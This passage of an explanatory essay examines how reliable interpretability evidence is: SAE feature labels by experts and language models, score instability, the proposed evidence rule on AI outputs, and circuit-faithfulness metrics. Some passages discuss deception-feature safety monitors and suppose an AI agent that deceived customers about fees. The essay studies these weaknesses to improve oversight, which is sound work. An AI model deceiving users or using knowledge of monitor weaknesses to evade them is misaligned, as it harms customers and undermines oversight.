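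Cohen's kappa between the experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, which researchers conventionally describe as moderate to substantial agreement. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were when choosing between "well explained" and "noisy". The kappas probably come from the features that two experts both labeled by hand. If so, they are imprecise, because any two experts shared only 16 to 25 such features. The software also favored ambiguous features, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher.

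### Scoring the experts

To score the experts, Kim and colleagues made reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had labeled by hand. One of the paper's authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, each labeled the features separately. The author then read the model's reasons and chose each final label without seeing what the experts had said. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature.

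The study reports its results as macro-F1, which combines two questions about each category. Precision is the share of the expert's labels in a category that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's labels in that category that the expert found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert calls 20 features noisy, the reference lists 25, and 15 are on both lists. Precision is 15/20, or 0.75, recall is 15/25, or 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Only 27 of the 233 reference features belonged to the two "missed" categories, so an expert who never used those categories could still match the reference on 88% of features, but would have a macro-F1 below 0.6.

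The experts' hand labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure agreement with one author's careful reading rather than whether the labels are correct. If a feature has a subtle pattern that both the expert and the author miss, both will call it noisy, and the expert's label will be scored as correct.

The classifiers did much worse, at 0.23 to 0.29, although the reference set contained many features that were unusually hard for them. Combining hand labels and classifier labels gave each expert a score of about 0.4. Pooling all three experts raised it to 0.62, but nearly all of that gain came from coverage. Each expert had judged only 85 to 106 of the reference features, and pooling replaced the classifier labels on the others with a colleague's hand labels. Across the three experts, this corrected 158 more labels than it made wrong. Majority voting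 could affect only the 33 features that at least two experts had judged, and it produced a net gain of nine. The pooled score is about the same as the experts' individual scores on hand labels, so the result is good evidence that three people can cover more features than one, but weak evidence that a panel judges a given feature better than a single expert.

Human judgment helped most with noisy features. Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a simple rule that assigned categories from automatic scores alone, most of which measure how well an explanation predicts where a feature is active. The rule's macro-F1 was 0.36, slightly below each expert's 0.4, but it found just 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts, with their classifiers, found 67–87% of the noisy features. However, they found only 55–75% of the well-explained features, compared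 with the rule's 84%.

Which mistakes are worse depends on what the labels are for. A developer who used the rule to choose features for a safety monitor would include many with no clear meaning, and might be reassured when those features did not activate. A developer who relied on the experts would discard some useful features, which could also be harmful if one of them was the only feature that tracked deception.

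### Reading the machine's explanation first

The first and third of the three experts studied a feature's examples and formed an idea of the pattern before looking at the language models' explanations. The second expert usually read the explanations first.

For feature 10361, the explanations centered on the word "missing". The second expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches, and marked the explanation as needing revision. On a closer look, this expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and changed the verdict to "well explained". The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues attribute these reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They found no sign of it in the two experts who looked at the examples first.

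This is weak evidence, since one person reversed three labels and nobody assigned the reading order at random. The second expert also had the highest score for hand labels, so the habit can't have done much harm overall. But the study could detect anchoring only when the expert noticed it and changed a label. If an expert reads "missing", finds a few examples that fit and accepts the explanation too easily, there is no reversal to count. The other two experts weren't fully protected from anchoring either, because in the first stage the interface printed the best-scoring explanation above each feature's examples.

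A machine's suggestion could be a particularly bad anchor if language models infer patterns too readily. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave people and nine language models stories in which two events might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion. On a scale where 4 was neutral, people rated the connection 4.3 on average, and the models 5.4. Nobody has shown the same gap for feature labels, though a set of twenty loosely related passages is also ambiguous evidence.

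Fingerprint examiners changed their answers when they knew what others had concluded. Here too, the remedy is for the analyst to write down a label before seeing anyone else's, and Kim and colleagues recommend that interfaces enforce this order. A suggestion can still be useful afterward. The first expert could find no pattern in feature 582, so they took the phrase "careful examination of records" from the explanations, checked it against the examples, and rejected it because several didn't match.

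### How far people agree about explanations

Most studies that compare human judges ask them to rate a finished explanation, which is easier than writing one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are related. In one example, a feature responds to words about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Two researchers with SAE experience rated the agent's account of the input-output relation for 40 features, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers.

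Two researchers judged whether the explanation for each of the 40 features was good enough to pass. One agreed with the automatic score on 38 features and the other on 37. They agreed with each other on 37, for a kappa of 0.826. They agreed less often when classifying the relation between input and output as equivalent in meaning, an understandable shift in meaning, or no coherent connection. On that task they agreed on only 28 of the 40 features, and kappa fell to 0.576. If each feature has one right answer, at least one researcher was wrong on each of the other 12, so their average error rate was at least 15%.

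The harder question also matters more for the paper's findings. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions have inputs and outputs that are not equivalent in meaning. That figure comes from a language model's answers to the same three-way question. Two experts can easily agree that an explanation sounds right and still disagree about what kind of feature it describes. Disagreements between "equivalent" and "shift" would affect the percentage, but disagreements between "shift" and "no connection" wouldn't.

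Agreement was far lower in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen people rated a chat system's answers to questions about the insides of two image models, with nine people rating the answers for each model. They scored seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness, from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for a single rater averaged about 0.06, so hardly any of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Yet 76–78% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other.

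Chouman and colleagues attribute the contrast to experts being consistently stricter than beginners, by about half a point, and say the raters otherwise largely agreed. A steady difference in strictness does lower this kind of correlation, but it can't fully explain the contrast, because the raters also disagreed about which qualities were strongest. Their agreement about rank order, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is complete, was 0.26 for one model and 0.08 for the other.

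The agreement within one point is also less impressive than it sounds, because raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would agree that closely 78% of the time. They would match exactly 33% of the time and have an average score of 4. The real raters matched exactly 32% of the time and had average scores of 4.01 and 4.05. They probably weren't answering at random, since the gap between experts and beginners was systematic. The answers may have been so similar in quality that the raters could barely tell them apart. In either case, the ratings can't show that one answer was better than another. The answers were not SAE labels, so the result gives no error rate for feature analysts, but it is a good reason to ask people for checkable predictions instead of opinions about quality.

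### Whether the label is finer than the evidence

The Supreme Court doubted that Carlson's inspection was precise enough for the distinctions he drew, and it found no sign that other tire experts drew them. We can also ask whether people who label features inspect them precisely enough for the distinctions they draw, and whether other experts draw the same ones.

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined how precise expert labels are. He reanalyzed 722 features from two language models. Researchers had labeled these features by hand for an earlier project, using only 235 different labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features, and 82% of features shared a label with at least one other. Someone who knew only a feature's label would still have to choose among about seven candidates on average.

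The labelers knew that their labels were approximate. They added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of those notes included hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes". The note on one "plural nouns" feature said "not sure if spurious". These reservations are lost when someone copies only the label into a diagram or a safety report.

Sharing a label isn't always a problem. Many of the 101 features are in different layers or different models, so researchers can tell them apart by location. If a researcher wants to know where a model represents singular and plural, "plural nouns" may be detailed enough. McCann's objection is stronger when a researcher says that a model uses "the" plural-noun feature to do something, because the label alone doesn't identify which one.

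He proposed a test of whether a label separates a feature from its closest neighbors, but did not run it. The tester finds other features that are active on similar texts, then pairs texts that activate the first feature with texts that activate only a neighbor. A judge sees the label and picks the text in each pair that activates the first feature. With the label "words starting with 'sta'", a judge choosing between "station" and "state" could only guess, and would be right about half the time. With "words starting with 'sta', other than 'state'", the judge would be right every time.

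The same test would suit a label such as "deception". The analyst would look for features active on fiction about liars, news reports of fraud and discussions of honesty, and check whether the label helps a judge tell the features' texts apart. If it doesn't, the evidence supports a broader label, such as "text about lying". *Beyond the Black Box* similarly describes its own labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

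There is less evidence on whether other analysts would draw the same distinctions. Kim's experts chose from five categories, Liu's researchers rated explanations that an AI agent had written, and McCann's data contain one label per feature. None of these studies compared labels that several experts had written from scratch for the same features. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how often a second expert, working alone, would also choose "deception" over "fiction in which characters lie".

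## Explanations written and scored by language models

Experts rarely have time to label the same feature twice, but a language model can label it repeatedly, so machine labeling is easier to test for consistency than human labeling. Researchers also use a second language model to grade each label, and often treat the grade as evidence that the label is right.

### From label to score

In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure for single neurons, and other researchers soon adapted it to SAE features. An explainer model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label. A scorer model receives the label and some test texts, without the feature's activity, and predicts what will activate the feature. Software then compares the predictions with the feature's recorded activity.

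In an example from the *C²R* study, Jin and colleagues gave an explainer 15 passages with the activating words marked, including mentions of a round bowl, circular features on the Moon and an itchy, round mosquito bite. The explainer's label was "words describing round or circular shapes". The scorer then had to pick which of 15 new snippets should activate the feature. Five of these clearly describe something circular, such as a crater or a flying disc. A sixth mentions the eleventh round of a racing series.

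Suppose the feature responds to the word "round" in any sense, so it is active on all six, but the scorer picks only the five about shapes. The scorer is right about 14 of the 15 snippets, or 93%. That sounds excellent, but a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about 9 of them, or 60%. Researchers often use a fairer measure called the AUC, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active text above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers it is simply the average of two shares:

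AUC = (share of active texts picked + share of inactive texts rejected) / 2 = (5/6 + 9/9) / 2 ≈ 0.92

The scorer that always answers "inactive" now gets (0 + 1) / 2, or 0.5, the same as guessing.

Picking out whole texts in this way is called detection. It is one of four scores that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared:

| Score | What the scorer does | What the software calculates | Result of guessing |
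|---|---|---|---:|
| Simulation | Rates how active the feature will be, from 0 to 10 | Correlation between predicted and real activity | 0 |
| Detection | Picks the texts that activate the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the words marked in a text fit the label | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept | Average precision, with texts ranked by real activity | Depends on how common the concept is |

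Purity works in the opposite direction from the others. The scorer sorts the texts by whether they express the concept, and the software discards the doubtful ones and checks whether the feature is most active on the texts that express it. Suppose the concept is circles, and the three texts on which the feature is most active are about circles, taxes and circles, in that order. No other text is about circles. The proportion of relevant texts is 1/1 down to the first text about circles and 2/3 down to the second, so the purity score is the average, about 0.83. If both texts about circles had come first, the score would have been 1.

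### Whether a score turns judgment into method

Scoring tests the label in a way that it can fail, and Carlson's tire inspection had no such test. Scoring also meets much of PCAST's definition of an objective method, because every step after the label is written runs automatically and other people can repeat those steps.

Some of the judgment has only moved to other steps, however. Scoring requires deciding what the label covers, for example whether "round shapes" includes a round of races, and no written rule settles that. Someone also has to choose the test texts, and that choice determines which mistakes the test can reveal.

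In van der Ben and colleagues' detection test, the scorer had to separate the ten texts that most activated a feature from ten random ones. Few random snippets of web text mention lying, so the explanations "deception" and "fiction in which characters lie" would probably both score well for the same feature. Telling them apart would require near misses, as in the test McCann proposed. The detection test also leaves out texts that activate the feature only weakly.

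A detection score therefore supports only the claim that the label separates the active texts in the test from the inactive ones. That claim is useful only if other texts of the same kind would produce a similar score.

### Scoring the same feature again

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores stay the same when researchers change details of the procedure that shouldn't matter much. They used SAE features from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times larger. Each comparison covered between 100 and 267 features. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring, while the researchers varied one of four things at a time:

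- the corpus, or collection of texts: two general web collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code;
- the draw: five random samples of 10 texts from the feature's 100 most active ones;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features. They treated 0.75 or more as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. In this table the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

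| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

An estimated share of variance can fall below zero when lasting differences between features are too small to detect, even though the true share can't be negative. The negative estimates mean that a feature's simulation or purity score on one draw gave essentially no information about its score on the next.

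Apart from fuzzing, the scores varied much more when the texts changed (top two rows) than when only the label's writer or wording changed (bottom two rows). So the scores depended more on the particular texts in the test than on the label. Feature 2208 is an extreme example, whose labels were nearly identical on all five draws but whose simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

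The averages can mislead in two ways. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. Independent noise in each feature's score would mostly cancel out in an average over some 240 features, so something about the draw must have moved many scores together. Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on all five draws, even though the ranking of individual features kept changing. The ranking changed partly because the scores were so similar, which is itself a reason not to rank features by them.

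Researchers rank features when they choose which ones to study or monitor. On Apertus, about nine of the ten features that scored best on simulation or detection stayed in the top ten after a paraphrase. After resampling, the top tens for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. A developer who picked the ten best-explained features for a safety monitor could therefore get an almost entirely different ten by sampling again.

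Fuzzing scores were unstable even when only a label's wording changed, so they seem to depend on phrasing as well as meaning. Heap and colleagues used this kind of score to find that labels for trained and random networks scored alike. Noise can't fully explain their result, though, because their control still scored close to chance.

Many papers use these scores to argue that one SAE design produces more understandable features than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and found that four choices in the labeling procedure together accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, for every score on both models. Design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where they report its share as 11% in one part of the paper and 15% in another, compared with 46–50% for the corpus alone. In the other seven cases, their detailed figures put it at 3% or less. These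 percentages exclude lasting differences between features, so they compare only the other influences. Design might also have accounted for more of the variation if one of the three SAEs had been much worse.

Some of the variation between corpora is legitimate. A feature that responds to legal citations should be easier to explain from court opinions than from computer code, and a lower score on code wouldn't make the label or the scorer unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point but add that it can't explain why scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The top ten features from the two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict. Two random sets of ten from about 190 features would share only about half a feature on average, so this only means there was almost no agreement.

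The study has other limits. It used texts of only 32 tokens and covered one layer of each model. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made wording look less important than it is. The researchers define the simulation score token by token, but their published prompt asks for one rating per text, so simulation's poor results may not apply to other versions of the method. They don't claim the same numbers would hold for other scorers or SAEs. But anyone who cites a score from a single draw should have some evidence that the next draw would give a similar one.

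### When people take the same test

In the *C²R* study, the three annotators did both the explainer's job and the scorer's. For each of 30 features, they summarized what the activating passages had in common, then predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 new snippets. They matched GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, and the lowest match for any one annotator was 96.7%. Chance explains little of this agreement. If a third of the snippets activated their feature, kappa would be about 0.94.

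People's scores agreed less with the model's about which features had good labels, and this result matters more for anyone using the scores to choose features. The correlation between a person's scores for the 30 features and the model's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. Most features scored highly, and with 15 snippets each answer was worth almost seven percentage points, so a few answers could decide the features' order.

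Jin and colleagues also tested a second scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues did not. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 made little difference. The average for each SAE design moved by less than one percentage point, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share some scoring tendencies.

The two studies are compatible. In the *C²R* study, the people and the model read the same passages and took the same test, and detection scores are fairly stable when the texts stay the same. High agreement shows that a language model can replace a person on this task without changing the results much, but not that either would do as well with different texts.

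Agreement also doesn't rule out a mistake that both make. If the 15 passages are unrepresentative, both may write a label that is too narrow, and test snippets chosen in the same way wouldn't expose the mistake. People are most useful as a check when they look for something the scorer ignores, and Kim's experts caught many incoherent features that had passed automatic scoring.

A good score also does not show what a feature does once it is active. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. One measured how well labels predicted the features' activity. The other measured how well strengthening a feature steered the model's output toward the feature's concept, such as cake. A language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

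SAEs with better labels were only slightly better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher label score would also steer better about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using features chosen for their strong effect on the model's next word, the correlation vanished. Errors in the two scores may partly explain the weak correlation, since noise makes correlations look smaller. Still, a developer who plans to suppress a model's deception feature needs evidence about what suppressing it does, which a detection score doesn't provide.

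### Who answers for a machine's opinion

When an analyst labels a feature and testifies about it, lawyers can ask what other labels might have fit. If a language model wrote the label, asking for its reasons isn't a useful substitute, because the answer would be new text rather than a record of how the model produced the label.

American courts have no settled rule for this situation. If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies and the judge examines whether relying on the AI was sound. It is unclear whether Rule 702 also applies when a party offers the output through a technician who ran the program but knows nothing about its reliability, or with only a certificate that the output is authentic. In August 2025 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 to cover those cases. It would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated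 evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

The committee received 59 written comments from the public by its deadline, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the draft, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI outputs often work like expert testimony.

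Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. Others feared that setting out how to introduce AI evidence without an expert might encourage people to try, the opposite of what the rule intended. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes this objection.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), one critic reported searching the case law and finding no example. The critic also thought such cases unlikely, because a technician who couldn't explain the technology would do badly under cross-examination. The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said her colleagues already see this kind of evidence. She distinguished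 a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from one that does an expert's work by analyzing the copy to find patterns or infer relationships.

At its May 2026 meeting, the committee considered three new versions. One would always require an expert to establish that the AI evidence is reliable, and another would also require an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, under which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. This version covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machine-generated evidence, and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

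In its draft note, the committee advises that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should in most cases find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The committee compares these systems to witnesses who rely on experience, and repeats the requirement that such witnesses explain how their experience leads to their conclusion. But it would also allow an expert to instead describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

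This is close to Denbeaux and Risinger's view that testing can justify trust in a skill that nobody can put into words. Judge Sullivan, a committee member, had made a similar distinction at an earlier meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that he said the lack of a witness who can explain a machine "doesn't mean it's not reliable", but does rule out the traditional *Daubert* analysis.

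The committee held off publishing the redraft for comment and decided to consult technical experts and practicing lawyers first, at a conference that LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) dates to October 15, 2026. It was still an open question whether the rule was needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a paper by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By autumn, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

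### Applying the redraft to a feature label

Suppose customers sue a company whose AI agent gave them false information about fees. The company says the agent made an honest mistake and offers a log in which a feature labeled "deception" stayed inactive. A language model wrote the label, and the company's only witness is the engineer who printed the log.

The redraft would apply, because a person who testified that this feature tracks deception would be giving an expert opinion. The company would therefore have to meet the same requirements for the machine's label. It would ordinarily need an expert, who could explain how the company trained the SAE, which texts the explainer read and how the scorer graded the label. But the expert couldn't explain why the explainer chose "deception" over "text about lying", because nobody knows how to trace that choice reliably. The company would have to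 rely on validation instead.

A high detection score would fit the draft note's criteria badly, though it is the obvious evidence to offer. The committee wants judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. A score based on random web text is weak evidence about conversations with customers, and van der Ben and colleagues found that scores change with the corpus. The committee also wants to know whether others can reproduce the output. The label might meet this criterion, since labels from different draws were usually similar in meaning, but the score might not. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and distrusting a score whose ICC is below 0.5, and none of the four scores in their study reached that level.

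The company is using the feature's inactivity as evidence that the agent wasn't being deceptive, so the judge needs to know how often the feature stays inactive when a model does deceive someone. Even a stable score wouldn't provide that error rate, because a detection test starts with texts that activate the feature and so can't count deceptions that leave it inactive.

The company could call an interpretability researcher to present the label. Rule 702 would then apply in the ordinary way, and the researcher would have to defend the label as if it were his or her own. Testifying only that the explainer produced the label and the scorer gave it a high score would be like Carlson's assurance that his method worked. A researcher who presented an AI agent's explanation of a circuit would have to defend that explanation in the same way.

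The customers' lawyers could rerun the explainer on new texts and show the jury any labels that contradict the first. The draft note similarly says an opponent might challenge an AI system's conclusion by pointing to its earlier inconsistencies. To rerun the explainer, the lawyers would need access to the model's activations. The draft note tells judges to consider whether the other side and independent evaluators have had access to the system. Without that access, the customers' expert could question the label's wording but couldn't test whether it was wrong.

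## Finding and interpreting circuits

To explain a circuit, an analyst has to identify which parts of a model matter for some behavior and what each part does. Software finds the parts, mostly by activation patching, and the analyst names what they do, mostly by craft judgment. Finding the parts also takes judgment, because the analyst has to make many choices before the software can run.

### The indirect-object circuit

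In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model scored it above "John" 99.3% of the time. They measured performance as the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56.

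The researchers searched GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for the relevant ones by working backward from the output. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If this shrank the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", the head had been favoring "Mary". Three heads stood out, so the researchers looked for earlier heads that influenced those three, and continued until they had traced the process back to the names in the sentence. The finished circuit had 26 heads.

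The three heads nearest the output put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. The researchers guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice, and a third group steers the name movers' attention away from him. The circuit as a whole finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

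The evidence for some of the other names was thinner. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They called eight of these "backup name mover heads", although only four closely resembled name movers, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses instead. They skipped some checks on two other groups for lack of time. They also noted that the "induction heads" in this circuit do a different job from the one such heads were originally named for.

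Each step involved choices that another competent analyst could have made differently:

| Step | Choice | In this study | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Sentences | 15 templates filled with random names | Other wordings |
| Finding | Components | Attention heads | Connections between heads, or single neurons |
| Finding | Replacement activations | Values from one sentence with three unrelated names | Zeros, or an average over many sentences |
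| Finding | Measure | Gap between the two names' scores | Probability of the right name |
| Finding | Cutoff | Heads whose effects stood out | A fixed threshold |
| Interpreting | Breadth of the name | "Name mover" | "Copies any word it attends to" |
| Interpreting | Grouping | Eight varied heads under one name | Several smaller groups |

Wang and colleagues tested the result more thoroughly than most. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences with unrelated names, and the remaining heads still produced a gap of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should get worse by similar amounts. This held for sets of heads chosen at random, but when the researchers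 searched for bad cases, they found sets for which the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09, so the circuit was missing something relevant.

The explanation also led to a testable prediction. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose "John" more often. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the successful prediction is better evidence than a label that merely sounds right.

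### What a faithfulness score measures

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. When they replaced the connections between heads instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Other variations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favored "John".

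Even the order of the arithmetic changes the result. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

Their explanation is that different tests measure different things. Replacing a head's activation with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average from similar sentences leaves that signal in place and removes only the information about which name to choose. A circuit could pass the second test and fail the first without either result being wrong.

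Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny model compiled from a written program, so they knew how it worked. One of its connections carried only the position of each token. Swapping in activations from another text leaves positions unchanged, so the connection looks irrelevant, but replacing the activations with zeros breaks the model. Earlier researchers had marked three automated search methods as imperfect because the methods used swaps, while the answer key was based on zeros. With an answer key based on swaps, all three got perfect scores.

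The direction of a patching experiment also matters, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Restoring original activations in a run on an altered sentence shows whether they are enough to bring back the answer. Putting altered activations into the original run shows whether the answer depends on them. For example, the model can use the name movers to find the answer but can do almost as well without them.

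The more faithful of two circuits can do worse on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found such pairs among circuits of the same size from the same search method. In one set of these pairs, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse.

Prompt wording is another source of variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for a separate circuit in each prompt. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object task. Wu and colleagues developed a better way to score connections, which made circuits more stable across new prompts from the same template but could not remove the differences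 between templates. In one case, they used a circuit found on a different sentence for a patch that should have encouraged plural verbs, and the model shifted toward singular ones.

### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

Papers and safety reports usually present the result of one combination of choices. Méloux and colleagues describe a circuit as a joint product of the model and the procedure for estimating it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, Ajay Pravin Mahale measured how much these choices can change the conclusion. He preregistered his plan and varied seven choices: the search objective, the method of replacing activations, the source of replacement sentences, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations.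 He applied them all to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and 7,561 produced a circuit that met his threshold rule.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might include in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The claim stated whether the circuit was mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involved. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the chance that two different settings picked at random give different claims:

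flip rate = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all claims] / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the total number of settings and n is the number that produced a particular claim. Suppose that, of 10 settings, five produce the claim "early layers", three produce "late layers" and two produce "middle layers". The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1, or 28, and N(N − 1) is 90. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

In the study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, produced by 41.1% of the settings, was that the behavior was distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it was sparse and mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a claim should be filed only if a large majority of defensible settings produce it, and even the lowest cutoff he considered was 80%.

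Requiring everyone to make one of the choices in the same way helped less than one might hope:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---:|
| All settings | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same method of replacing activations | 70.1% |
| Same size threshold | 70.7% |
| Same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The last row shows that much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections out of 32,491. That row is also the fairest figure for anyone who cares mainly about where in the model a behavior occurs. Even when two defensible analyses find circuits of the same size, they have more than a one-in-four chance of disagreeing about the layers.

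With size fixed but still mentioned in the claim, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search methods were therefore detecting something real about the model, although the advantage held only for circuits of up to 200 connections. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always gave the same claim, but only because they touched nearly every component.

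Pairs of ten-connection circuits account for almost nine-tenths of the conflicts that remain when size is fixed, judging by Mahale's figures for each size. Circuits that small got only about 51% of the examples right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. An analyst would struggle to defend a circuit that can't do the task, even if it came from published settings. But excluding these circuits wouldn't remove the problem, since claims from circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections still conflicted in more than half of pairs. The claims all agreed only at 5,000 connections and above.

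The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale considers this the limitation most likely to change the numbers. He registered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when he published. The threshold rule also discarded settings unevenly. It kept nearly all the settings for one of the four metrics, so that metric made up 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%.

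Miller and colleagues' point about different questions is a serious objection to the headline number. If one setting tests how the model knows that a name comes next and another tests how it chooses the name, different answers don't conflict. But holding the replacement method fixed lowered the flip rate by only about three points, so this difference explains little of the disagreement. Readers also can't tell from a filed claim that "the behavior is mainly in early layers" which question the analyst asked, so an analyst who relies on this defense should state the question in the claim.

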